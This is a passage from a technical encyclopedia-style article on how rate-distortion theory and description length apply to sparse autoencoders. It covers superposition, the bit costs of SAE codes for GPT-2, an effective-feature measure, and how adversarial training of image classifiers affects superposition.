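# Rate-distortion theory applied to sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

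## Sparse autoencoders and rate-distortion theory

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It approximates the vector of numbers that the larger network produces at some layer as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a long learned list. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe a signal within a given amount of error. An SAE also produces a short, inexact description of a signal, and since 2024 several groups have used rate-distortion theory to work out what a good SAE should look like and why trained ones often learn directions that match no single concept.

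### What a sparse autoencoder does

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, usually starts from activations. When GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, processes text, each layer produces a vector x of d = 768 numbers for every word or word fragment. Single coordinates are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things.

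The usual explanation is superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can give each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions, with some crosstalk between concepts. Elhage and colleagues proposed this in 2022 with a toy model, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes. The toy network compresses a list f of n concept strengths into d < n neurons with a matrix, x = Mf, and reconstructs the list as ReLU(Mᵀx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The off-diagonal entries of MᵀM measure how far each concept leaks into the others. The more often a concept's strength is zero, the more concepts the trained network packs into the same neurons (five into two, for instance), because few concepts are present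 together and the ReLU suppresses the small leaks.

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder and a decoder compute

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Az + b

The vector z has m entries, with m much larger than d. Each entry is a latent, each column of the matrix A is the atom belonging to that latent, and the atoms together form the dictionary. Training adjusts W, A, b and c so as to minimise, on average over a great many activations,

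‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the sum of the latents' absolute values, which pushes most latents to exactly zero. A larger λ strengthens this push. Without the penalty, a network with this many latents could copy x from input to output and explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. They therefore use a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so that only the squared error has to be minimised.

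Two numbers describe the resulting SAE: its width m and its L0, which is the average number of latents active on one input (with TopK, L0 is k). *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses the example of an SAE for GPT-2 small with a width of 25,000 and an L0 of 65. This SAE accounts for 93% of the variance of the activations, leaving 7% as error. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE has 16 million latents and was trained on activations from GPT-4.

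Researchers hope that each latent will be monosemantic, meaning aligned with one concept, but trained SAEs depart from this in several ways. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one latent, typically as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues (2023) reported dozens of latents for the letter "P", each for a different context, which Ayonrinde and colleagues cite as a waste of dictionary space. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one already carries its direction. For example, an "animal" latent stays at zero on birds because the "bird" atom includes the animal direction. In feature hedging, one latent mixes concepts that occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) attribute this in *Feature Hedging* to a shortage of latents combined with the squared-error loss.

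An SAE can have low reconstruction error and a small L0 without learning interesting structure. Gao and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by keeping an atom for every possible activation. Specifying one atom from an endless list takes many bits, which a measure of description length includes but a count of active latents does not.

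### Shannon's problem

Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, considered a source that produces a sequence of letters and a table giving the distortion from reproducing any letter as any other. He showed that if the receiver can accept an average distortion D, the source behaves for coding purposes like one with an information rate R(D). Cover and Thomas (1991) give the textbook version in *Elements of Information Theory*. A source emits symbols independently from one fixed distribution. A distortion measure ρ(x, x̂) gives the error from replacing x with x̂. For numbers and vectors, the common choice is squared error, largely for convenience. An encoder maps each block of n symbols to a whole number between 1 and 2ⁿᴿ, which takes nR bits to write down, so R is the rate in bits per symbol. A decoder uses that number to look up a block in the codebook,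 a fixed list of 2ⁿᴿ blocks, and outputs it.

To say how small R can be, one needs two measures of information. The entropy of a random variable X,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

is the average number of bits per symbol that the best code needs, over a long run, to record X without error. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has an entropy of only 0.47, since a good code can deal cheaply with the long runs of tails. The mutual information of X and X̂,

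I(X; X̂) = H(X) − H(X | X̂)

is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning X̂. Here H(X | X̂) stands for the entropy that remains in X afterwards. If the two variables are independent the mutual information is zero, and if X̂ determines X it equals H(X). The rate-distortion function is then

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all p(x̂ | x) with E[ρ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

The minimum is the least information x̂ can carry about x under any random rule that turns x into x̂ and keeps the average distortion within D. For a fair coin and a tolerance of one wrong flip in ten, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per flip, nearly half the 1 bit per flip that an exact record needs.

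The coding theorem connects this minimum with codebooks. For any rate above R(D), there are codes whose average distortion is arbitrarily close to D, provided the blocks are long enough. Conversely, no code with average distortion D has a rate below R(D), whatever functions its encoder and decoder compute and however long they take. Cover and Thomas prove the first half by drawing codebook entries at random from the distribution of x̂ under the optimal rule. A random entry matches a given source block well with probability roughly 2⁻ⁿᴵ, where n is the block length and I is the minimal mutual information, so a codebook with somewhat more than 2ⁿᴵ entries almost certainly contains a good match. The proof shows that such codes exist but does not provide a practical one, and searching a random list of that length would be infeasible for any sizeable n.

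Encoding symbols in long blocks can reduce the error even when the symbols are independent. If a single number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ² is encoded with one bit, the best method is to send the sign and have the decoder return plus or minus 0.80σ, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.363σ². Encoding many such numbers jointly, still at one bit each, can lower the error towards 0.25σ².

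### The Gaussian case

That limit of 0.25 follows from the best-known formula of the theory. For a Gaussian source under squared error,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D up to σ², and zero above that

Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe × variance). Before X̂ is known, the entropy of X is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). The error X − X̂ has a mean square of at most D, so once X̂ is known, the remaining entropy of X is at most ½ log₂(2πeD). X̂ must therefore carry at least the difference, ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, which is the formula. Cover and Thomas give a rule that attains this bound exactly.

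A geometric argument gives the same result. A block of n samples almost always lies in or very near a ball of radius √(nσ²), and each codebook entry covers a smaller ball of radius √(nD). The number of entries needed to cover the large ball is at least the ratio of the two volumes, (σ²/D)ⁿᐟ². Taking the base-2 logarithm of this ratio and dividing by n gives ½ log₂(σ²/D).

Solving the formula for the error gives D = σ² × 2⁻²ᴿ, so each additional bit per dimension divides the squared error by four. If activations were Gaussian with independent coordinates of equal variance, leaving 7% of the variance unexplained, as the GPT-2 SAE does, would require ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.92 bits per dimension. Leaving 1% would require 3.32. These figures are upper bounds, because no other source of the same variance needs more bits than a Gaussian for a given squared error. Real activations need fewer bits if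 they have structure that a code can exploit.

Equal variance is also a simplification. Suppose the components of a vector are independent Gaussians with different variances, and their errors may add up to at most D. Each bit given to a component quarters its remaining error, so bits reduce the total error most where the remaining error is largest. The best allocation therefore evens out the errors, using a level θ chosen so that they add up to D. Every component with a variance above θ receives ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ) bits and has an error of exactly θ. Every component with a variance below θ receives no bits; the decoder returns its mean, so its error equals its variance. Cover and Thomas call this reverse water-filling.

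With variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 and a level of 0.5, the first component gets 1.5 bits, the second gets 0.5 and the third gets none, for a total error of 1.25. Dividing the same 2 bits evenly among the three would leave an error of 2.08. For correlated components, the same method applies to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal axes of the data.

This scheme allocates bits to the same components for every input, whereas an SAE selects a few atoms separately for each activation, from a dictionary with more atoms than the activation has dimensions.

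### The two objectives side by side

A Lagrange multiplier turns "minimise the information subject to a limit on the error" into the minimisation of a single sum. In that form Shannon's problem and SAE training have the same outline:

Shannon: minimise E‖x − x̂‖² + β I(x; x̂) over all p(x̂ | x)

SAE: minimise E‖x − x̂‖² + λ E‖z‖₁ over W, A, b and c

Both β and λ set how much squared error a unit of rate must remove to be worth including, so higher values give shorter, cruder descriptions. Because R(D) is convex, varying β traces out the whole curve. SAE researchers do something similar when they train a series of SAEs with different values of λ and plot error against L0. TopK training corresponds to fixing the rate and minimising the distortion.

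Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) make the parallel explicit in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* by imagining a sender and a receiver who agree on the SAE's parameters in advance. For each activation, the sender computes the latent vector z and sends only z, which the receiver decodes. The rate is the expected number of active latents (L0), and the distortion is the mean squared error. The counterpart to R(D) is the lowest L0 that any SAE in a given class can reach with error at or below D.

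| Rate-distortion theory | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Source symbol | Activation vector x |
| Transmitted index | Code z: which latents are active, and how strongly |
| Codebook | Dictionary A, or strictly all the sums of atoms that an allowed code can produce |
| Rate | Sparsity, usually L0 |
| Distortion | Squared error ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Multiplier β | Penalty weight λ, or the choice of k |

If k = 1 and an active latent can only take the value 1, the dictionary is a codebook in exactly Shannon's sense (leaving the bias b aside), with m entries that each take log₂ m bits to identify. With 65 active latents of varying strength, the codebook is the enormous set of weighted sums that the atoms can form. An SAE can count as compression even though it turns 768 numbers into 25,000, because nearly all of the 25,000 are zero and the sender has to specify only the nonzero ones.

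Researchers disagree about what belongs in the rate row, with Bereska and colleagues using the L1 norm and Ayonrinde and colleagues using a number of bits. The parallel is also only formal, since SAE training searches a narrow family of encoders and decoders, while Shannon's minimum is taken over all possible encoders and decoders. Bereska and colleagues apply the theory to both the network and the SAE. In their account, the network already solves a rate-distortion problem because it must pass the information its task requires through a layer of limited width, which results in superposition. The SAE then solves a second rate-distortion problem on the activations.

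### From image patches to language models

Dictionary learning predates its use on language models. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, presents the SAE as classical sparse coding applied to activations instead of images or audio. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists K-SVD among the field's foundations. Aharon and colleagues published this method in 2006 for learning dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. K-SVD alternates between finding sparse codes for a given dictionary and improving the dictionary for given codes. It was used to remove noise from photographs by cutting the picture into small overlapping patches, rebuilding each patch from a few atoms, and averaging the results where patches overlap.

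Dictionary learning used description length well before it used SAEs. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011; journal version 2012), Ramírez and Sapiro objected that users of the denoising method had to set six parameters by hand, including the number of atoms, and could judge their choices only by how the final picture looked. They instead used Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest description of the data and the model together. Their total includes the bits needed to describe the coefficients, the reconstruction errors and the dictionary. They find the best model for each combination of sparsity limit and dictionary size, then keep the combination with the smallest total. An extra atom is worth adding only if it saves more bits elsewhere than are needed to describe it.

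Description length also sets the relative weight of the error and the code. An ideal code uses a length of −log P for an outcome of probability P. If the errors are Gaussian with a known variance σ², their code length in natural-log units is ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the noise level sets the trade-off, as λ does in SAE training. Earlier work on wavelets had used this simple error model. Ramírez and Sapiro replaced it with models that tolerate outliers, and they rounded the coefficients to finite precision because an unrounded real number has no finite description.

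In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, trained SAEs on the activations of language models and found many latents that people could interpret. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied description length to these SAEs in 2024, and earlier work of this kind includes that of Ramírez and Sapiro. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the decoder as part of the message, but it is sent only once, so its share of the total becomes negligible as the number of activations grows. Mencattini and colleagues assume that the sender and receiver already have the decoder, and leave it out of the rate.

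## How the cost of a sparse code is measured

After the sender and receiver agree on a decoder, the sender must still transmit one latent vector for every activation. Researchers have measured the cost of that vector in four ways. L0 counts the active latents, and L1 adds up their values. The other two measures are in bits. One is an upper bound that depends only on the number of active latents, the total number of latents and the precision of the coefficients. The other is the sum of the latents' individual entropies.

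### Counting latents and adding up their values

The L0 rate that Mencattini and colleagues use counts every active latent as one unit, regardless of its strength, how often it is active, or the size of the dictionary. Ignoring the dictionary's size can reverse a ranking. An SAE with 60 active latents out of 1,000,000 has a lower L0 than one with 65 out of 25,000, but identifying each active latent takes about 20 bits in the first and 15 in the second. With 7 bits for each coefficient, the totals are roughly 1,616 and 1,405 bits.

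L0 is also hard to train on, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. L1 does respond to small changes, and it penalizes strongly active latents more than weakly active ones. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the L1 penalty as the description length of the code for each sample.

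That interpretation depends on what the receiver expects. Suppose the receiver expects a latent's value z to follow an exponential distribution with mean s, and the sender rounds values to a small step δ. An ideal code then needs

−log₂(probability of z) ≈ z/(s ln 2) + log₂(s/δ) bits

The first term is proportional to z, so its sum over all latents is the L1 norm times a constant. Every latent also adds the second term, including the thousands that are zero, because an exponential distribution gives no special weight to exact zeros. This makes the exponential distribution a poor model of a sparse code. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) corrects for this with probability models that allow for the large number of zeros.

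L1 has a more basic problem with scale. An atom aⱼ contributes aⱼzⱼ to the reconstruction, and for any positive number c,

aⱼzⱼ = (c aⱼ)(zⱼ/c)

If an atom of length 1 has a latent of value 3, stretching the atom to length 10 and shrinking the latent to 0.3 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the L1 penalty from 3 to 0.3. Without a constraint on atom length, an SAE could push its penalty towards zero without switching off any latents. Ramírez and Sapiro therefore require every atom to have a length of at most 1. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists atoms of length exactly 1 and penalties that account for scale as remedies. A penalty on zⱼ‖aⱼ‖ would be of the second kind, because this rescaling leaves the product unchanged. The rescaling also doesn't change L0, or the number of bits needed for the code if s and δ shrink along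 with the latent.

Fixing the length of the atoms does not stop L1 from shrinking latents that should be active. If an activation is exactly a times one atom of length 1, the training loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the latent is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.04, even though the SAE has picked the right atom. The shrinkage saves almost no bits, because 0.8 takes about as many to encode as 1. According to the survey, gates and thresholds can reduce this bias. The survey treats recovering the true concepts as a separate problem, since correlated inputs can leave several dictionaries equally plausible even without shrinkage.

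### The bit count for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues bound the description length of a code by

k(B + log₂ m)

Each of the k active latents needs B bits for its value and log₂ m bits to say which of the m latents it is. For the GPT-2 SAE with k = 65 and m = 25,000, they set B = 7, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, since the latents are never negative. An index takes 14.6 bits, so the indices come to 950 bits and the values to 455. The total is 1,405 bits per token, a token being a word or word fragment. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376. (Raw activations can be negative, and a sign bit for each would raise this to 6,144.)

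Their second comparison is the sparse extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every activation that GPT-2 could produce on a sequence of 128 tokens, so that a single latent is active each time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences, so identifying one takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. Their formula adds 7 bits for the one coefficient, giving about 2,006 bits. The published figure is 13,993, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7.

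When a reader asked about the number online, the team confirmed the multiplication and said it accounted for the bits in a float. They acknowledged that one might not want to treat these latents as having a numerical value, in which case 1,999 bits would be right, but noted that this still exceeds 1,405. They added that the example was meant as an illustration and that SAEs should do better in practice because some latents are much more common than others. The correction reduces the margin from a factor of ten to about 1.4.

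The SAE's own figure is too high as well. A list of 65 indices records an order, and the decoder has no use for the order because it simply adds up the atoms. The sender only needs to identify which set of 65 latents is active, and that takes

log₂ (25,000 choose 65) ≈ 648 bits

The saving of 302 bits is the logarithm of the number of ways to order 65 items. *H-DDCM* (2026) describes a compression scheme for images and video that uses the same idea. The encoder sorts the indices of its active atoms and transmits the position of that set in a numbered list of all possible sets. With the values included, the GPT-2 code is 1,103 bits long. If the number of active latents varies from token to token, the sender must also transmit that number, which takes at most 15 bits.

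| Description of one GPT-2 activation | Bits | Share of variance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, 7 bits per number | 5,376 | Rounding only |
| One atom per possible activation, published figure | 13,993 | None |
| One atom per possible activation, by the formula | 2,006 | None |
| SAE, indices sent as a list | 1,405 | 7% |
| SAE, indices sent as a set | 1,103 | 7% |

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance and the alternatives lose essentially none. This difference accounts for most of the drop from 5,376 to 1,405 bits. Under the Gaussian formula, an ideal code for the raw activation that also loses 7% of the variance needs at most 1.92 bits per dimension, or 1,473 bits in total. The SAE uses about 5% fewer bits than this with a list of indices and 25% fewer with a set.

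### Adding up entropies

The bit bound and the set count both treat all latents as equally likely to fire. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a better code, which gives common events shorter descriptions than rare ones and so reduces the average description length to the entropy.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to each latent separately and add up the results. If latent i fires with probability pᵢ, its cost per token is

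h(pᵢ) + pᵢ × (entropy of its value when active)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the cost of saying whether it fired. When all 25,000 latents fire equally often, with 65 active on average, the firing pattern costs 652 bits by this method, almost the same as the 648 for an unordered set. Unequal frequencies bring it down. Suppose that 1,000 of the latents each fire on 5% of tokens and so supply 50 of the 65, while the other 24,000 share the remaining 15 between them. L0 and the bit bound stay exactly where they were, but the firing pattern now costs only 468 bits. A sender who kept using the code designed for equal frequencies would still pay 652. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the name redundancy to an excess of this kind, the extra length that results from encoding data with the wrong distribution.

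The sum of the latents' entropies overestimates the number of bits needed to encode the whole vector when the latents depend on one another. The number needed is the joint entropy, which never exceeds the sum and equals it only when the latents are independent. For example, if two latents each fire on a tenth of tokens, and always on the same tokens, 0.47 bits per token are enough to encode both, but the sum is 0.94.

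Ayonrinde and colleagues accept the extra bits to preserve what they call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together should be the sum of the explanations of each one. A person can study 25,000 latents one at a time but not the 300 million or so pairs they form, let alone the larger groups. A code that exploited every dependence between latents would be shorter, but a reader would have to know all those dependences to understand it. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow one kind of dependence, a tree in which a child latent can fire only if its parent does, so the sender can skip the child whenever the parent does not fire. The child's expected code length is then a conditional entropy, and a reader can still understand each tree separately.

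### How finely to round

The number of bits needed to send a latent's value depends on how coarsely the sender rounds it. Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the precision by experiment. They set a tolerance for the loss, train SAEs that meet it, then round the latents more and more coarsely until the loss falls outside the tolerance. The loss can be either the SAE's squared error or the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. The coarsest acceptable rounding gives B and the bins for the entropy calculation.

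They applied this procedure to SAEs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. With a tolerance of 0.0150 for the mean squared error, rounding each active latent to about 5 bits changed the error by roughly 0.0001. The 7 bits in the GPT-2 example are an assumption about reasonable precision, not a result of this procedure. If 5 bits were enough there too, the total would fall from 1,103 to 973 bits.

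Rounding to a step δ produces a mean squared error of about δ²/12 per coefficient. If the k active atoms have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular, the errors add up to about kδ²/12. Halving the step quarters this error and takes one more bit for each active latent, or 65 more bits per token in the GPT-2 example. The Gaussian formula gives the same fourfold reduction per added bit, so a few bits per latent reduce the rounding error substantially. Once that error is small compared with the error the SAE makes without rounding, further precision has almost no effect on the total.

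Latents differ in how much precision they need, since some may act as on-off switches and others may carry graded information. Using one rounding step for all of them wastes fewer bits if the rate is measured as an entropy. A latent that takes only two values has an entropy of at most 1 bit however fine the step, whereas the formula k(B + log₂ m) counts the full B bits each time the latent fires. Forcing every latent to be binary would remove the 455 bits for values. The survey of SAEs cautions that binary codes also change the trade-off between rate and distortion. An SAE that cannot vary the strength of its atoms may need more of them to reach the same error.

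Many treatments of description length ignore the rounding step δ. They approximate the probability of a value z as p(z)δ, where p is the density, and drop the resulting term −log₂ δ because it is the same for every model under comparison. Ramírez and Sapiro object that the best step in their framework is often too coarse for the approximation to hold. The 2010 work on sparse coding criticizes earlier studies of wavelets for the same reason. As a test, it requires a model that is said to compress the data to produce an actual code shorter than a plain listing of the data.

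### Sending the decoder as well

A receiver cannot decode the latents without the dictionary, so a two-part code includes both. The first message specifies the model, which here is the dictionary, and the second uses the latents to describe the data in terms of that model. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the latents to a program's source code and the decoder to the compiler that makes it executable.

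The sender transmits the decoder only once, so its share of the total shrinks as the dataset grows. The GPT-2 SAE's decoder has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million weights. At 8 bits each, they take 153.6 million bits, as much as the latents for about 109,000 tokens at 1,405 bits per token. Spread over a million tokens, the decoder adds 154 bits per token, and over 100 million tokens it adds 1.5 bits per token.

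The decoder cannot be left out of the total if the dictionary grows along with the data. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for each of a billion activations. An index into it takes only 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. (The earlier example needed 1,999 bits because it counted every possible sequence of tokens, nearly all of which no one will ever write.) But each atom has 768 weights, so at 8 bits per weight the decoder takes 6,144 bits per activation, however large the collection becomes. The dictionary has become a copy of the data, and the total reflects this only if it includes the decoder.

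Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, extend the two-part code to four parts. Their method sorts atoms into blocks that switch on and off together, and an ordinary SAE is the special case of one atom per block. For that case the cost per activation is

log₂ (m choose k) + cost of the values + cost of the residual + (cost of the dictionary)/N

where N is the number of activations that share the dictionary. The residual x − x̂ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Charging for it deals with the mismatch in the GPT-2 comparison, because every code now has to pay its way down to the same final distortion. An SAE with a large error gets a cheap code and an expensive residual.

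This total doesn't use a fixed B. A latent that fires with probability pᵢ, and whose value has variance σᵢ² when it fires, takes pᵢ × ½ log₂(σᵢ²/δ) bits, where δ is the permitted distortion, or no bits if the variance is below δ. The bits for the residual are a similar sum over the principal axes of its covariance matrix. Both calculations are reverse water-filling, though Fel and colleagues actually use ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) to avoid a jump as a variance crosses the threshold. Each free parameter of the dictionary takes ½ log₂ N bits, so the precision of the weights rises slowly with the amount of data. Under this rule, the GPT-2 dictionary would take 1,405 bits per token when spread over about 115,000 tokens, which is close to the token count for 8-bit weights.

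Fel and colleagues decide how much distortion to permit by rounding the activations themselves and measuring the effect on tasks that use them. They fed rounded activations from DINOv3, a vision model, to simple linear classifiers that they had already trained and kept fixed. Labelling images and outlining objects worked about as well as before until rounding had destroyed about 20% of the variance, but estimating depth kept 95% of its accuracy only while the loss stayed below about 10%. One distortion limit therefore does not suit every use of the same activations.

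In the reported totals, most bits go to specifying which atoms are active. Grouping atoms into blocks reduces that number because one label covers a whole block. Specifying 48 active atoms individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. Specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192, with three atoms in each, takes 164 bits, although L0 is still 48.

### L1 as a budget

Bereska and colleagues chose L1 as their rate for a different purpose, to measure how heavily a network relies on superposition. Their account has two rate-distortion problems, one for the network and one for the SAE. Let u be the network's input, x the activation at some layer, f the part of the network after that layer, and y the correct output.

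Network: minimise I(u; x), with E[error of f(x) on y] ≤ D₁

SAE: minimise E‖z‖₁, with E‖x − x̂‖² ≤ D₂

The distortion in the first problem is the damage to the network's performance on its task. This problem motivates measuring the second, but the experiments do not estimate the mutual information in the first.

They prefer L1 because it works like a budget, in which a latent can take a large value only if doing so sufficiently reduces the reconstruction error. In their view, L0 ignores the strength of each latent, and a sum of squares gives too much weight to occasional large values. They support the budget comparison by stating that the value of an active latent equals 1/λ times the overlap between its atom and the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. However, differentiating the loss shows that, for an atom of length 1, the value is that overlap minus λ/2, the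 same shrinkage as before. Larger contributions still go with larger values, so the comparison holds loosely.

Their measure starts from each latent's share of the total activation over a large sample:

pᵢ = (sum of |zᵢ|) / (sum of |zⱼ| over all latents j)

The shares add up to 1, so they have an entropy, here in natural-log units, and its exponential is the number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

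Five latents with equal shares give F = 5. Four latents with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give F = 2.56, because three of them contribute little. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer, so five equal features in two neurons score 2.5. A score above 1 counts as lossy compression.

This entropy differs from the one that Ayonrinde and colleagues compute, which is the number of bits needed to send a code. F describes how evenly the total activation is spread over the dictionary. If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100 whether one of them fires at a time or fifty do, although the number of bits needed to send the code differs greatly. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and cite Shannon's theorem on lossless coding. That theorem applies to symbols that arrive one at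 a time from a list, but an SAE activates many latents at once, so the step from entropy to neurons is an analogy. F is best read as an index of diversity.

### Testing the count of effective features

F can still be checked as an index on networks whose superposition is known. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced, each compressing 20 concepts into 5 neurons, and varied how often the concepts were absent. They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each network's activations. F computed from the SAEs correlated at 0.94 with the superposition they measured directly from the toy networks' weights. When they applied an older measure based on the size of the weights to the SAEs, it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the correct values lay between 1 and 4. The decoder in these SAEs is the transpose of the encoder matrix, so the SAEs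 cannot offset longer atoms with smaller latents.

In a harder test, Bereska and colleagues checked whether F levels off as the dictionary grows. They used a network with 64 hidden neurons that took three groups of four bits and had learned to determine whether a selected group contained an odd number of ones. The dictionary ranged from half the size of the hidden layer to 16 times its size. F levelled off when λ was 0.1 or above, but at 0.01 it kept growing as the SAE divided features into finer and finer pieces. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Because F depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the network, they advise using it only to compare networks under identical settings.

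They then applied it to several questions, in what they describe as exploratory work:

- **Dropout.** This training method switches off neurons at random, and earlier work had found that it makes neurons respond to more concepts. F nevertheless fell by up to 50%. Their explanation is that the network stores each feature in several neurons as insurance and so has room for fewer features.
- **Compiled programs.** Tracr is a tool that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. For a program that reverses a sequence, the compiled network had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features; for sorting there were about 10. When they squeezed the networks into fewer dimensions, the ratio of features to dimensions rose to 1 and stopped there, after which performance collapsed. These tasks use most of their features on every input,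 and superposition depends on features being mostly absent.
- **Grokking.** Some networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule. In a network learning addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply at the moment of generalisation. It had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of model complexity, though the result comes from a single training run.
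- **Pythia-70M.** In this small language model, F peaked at an early layer and then fell, rose and fell again. The sources of the peak figure conflict: the text gives 5,600 effective features out of 21,000 active latents in the second feed-forward block, and a chart of the same block shows 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. With 512 neurons, the lower count would make it 11 times.

### Superposition and adversarial attacks

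The largest set of experiments concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition might cause this weakness. When features share neurons, a small change to one feature also affects others, and an attacker could exploit this interference. If so, adversarial training, which trains a network on such inputs, should reduce superposition.

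Bereska and colleagues trained several types of network against attacks of four strengths, from 0 (no adversarial training) to 0.3, on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each condition, they fitted a line to F, the number of effective features, against attack strength and divided its slope by F at strength 0. A positive slope means that adversarial training increased F.

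The slopes were positive on some tasks and negative on others. On tasks with two classes, F grew to as much as twice its starting value. On tasks with ten classes, it fell by as much as 60%, with the largest drops in early layers. Each step up in the number of classes, from two to three to five to ten, lowered the slope by 0.745 on average, with a standard error of 0.122. Increasing the size of the network raised the slope. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image classifier, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the late layers gained up to four times as many, an effect that weakened in narrower versions of the network.

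Bereska and colleagues distinguish networks with spare capacity, which add features that help them withstand attacks, from networks already strained by their task, which have to drop features. This counts against the claim that robustness always requires less superposition. The experiments varied the training and measured F but never changed superposition directly, so they leave open whether superposition causes vulnerability in networks with little spare capacity.

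Several results do not fit the account. With three classes, mild adversarial training often raised F and stronger training then lowered it, sometimes below its starting value. Some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The statistical evidence was weaker for fully connected networks (p ≈ 0.09) than for convolutional ones (p < 0.02), and Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

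Using L1 as the rate adds further uncertainty. All the SAEs in these experiments used λ = 0.1, but how strongly a given λ favours sparsity depends on the scale of the activations. If adversarial training doubles the size of a layer's activations, the squared error grows fourfold and the L1 penalty only twofold, which has the same effect as halving λ. The parity experiment showed that a weaker penalty can raise F without any change in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends that comparisons between SAEs record how the inputs were centred and scaled and the length of the atoms. These details would help to separate a change in the features from a change in their scale.

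## The best any dictionary can do on unstructured data

When an SAE reconstructs activations well from a few latents, that is evidence that it has found structure in them, but the strength of the evidence depends on how well a dictionary of the same size could do on unstructured data. The earlier comparison between the GPT-2 SAE and an ideal Gaussian code assumed 7 bits for each latent's value. Some older theorems from signal processing avoid that assumption. They allow coefficients to take any real value, without counting the bits needed to store them, and limit only the number of atoms.

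Unstructured data here means white Gaussian noise, whose d coordinates are independent and have the same variance σ², so no direction is more likely than another. If the same k atoms are used for every input, the best approximation is the projection onto the k-dimensional subspace they span. This captures k/d of the variance, so with d = 768 and k = 65 it leaves 91.5% unexplained. An SAE can do better because it chooses k atoms separately for each input from a dictionary of m atoms.

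### A lower bound on the error

Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, worked out how much this choice can help. Their interest was in cleaning noisy signals by replacing each one with the nearest sum of k atoms. The method works if the dictionary fits the signal well and the noise badly, but a larger dictionary fits both better. They therefore needed to know how closely any dictionary could fit pure noise. If D is the mean squared error per coordinate, their bound is

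D/σ² ≥ (1 − k/d) × (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) × (m choose k)^(−2/(d−k))

The bound holds for every dictionary of m atoms, even when the encoder finds the best k atoms and the best coefficients for each input. The proof turns the sparse approximation into a code, then applies the rate-distortion function, which gives the lowest distortion any code can achieve at a given rate.

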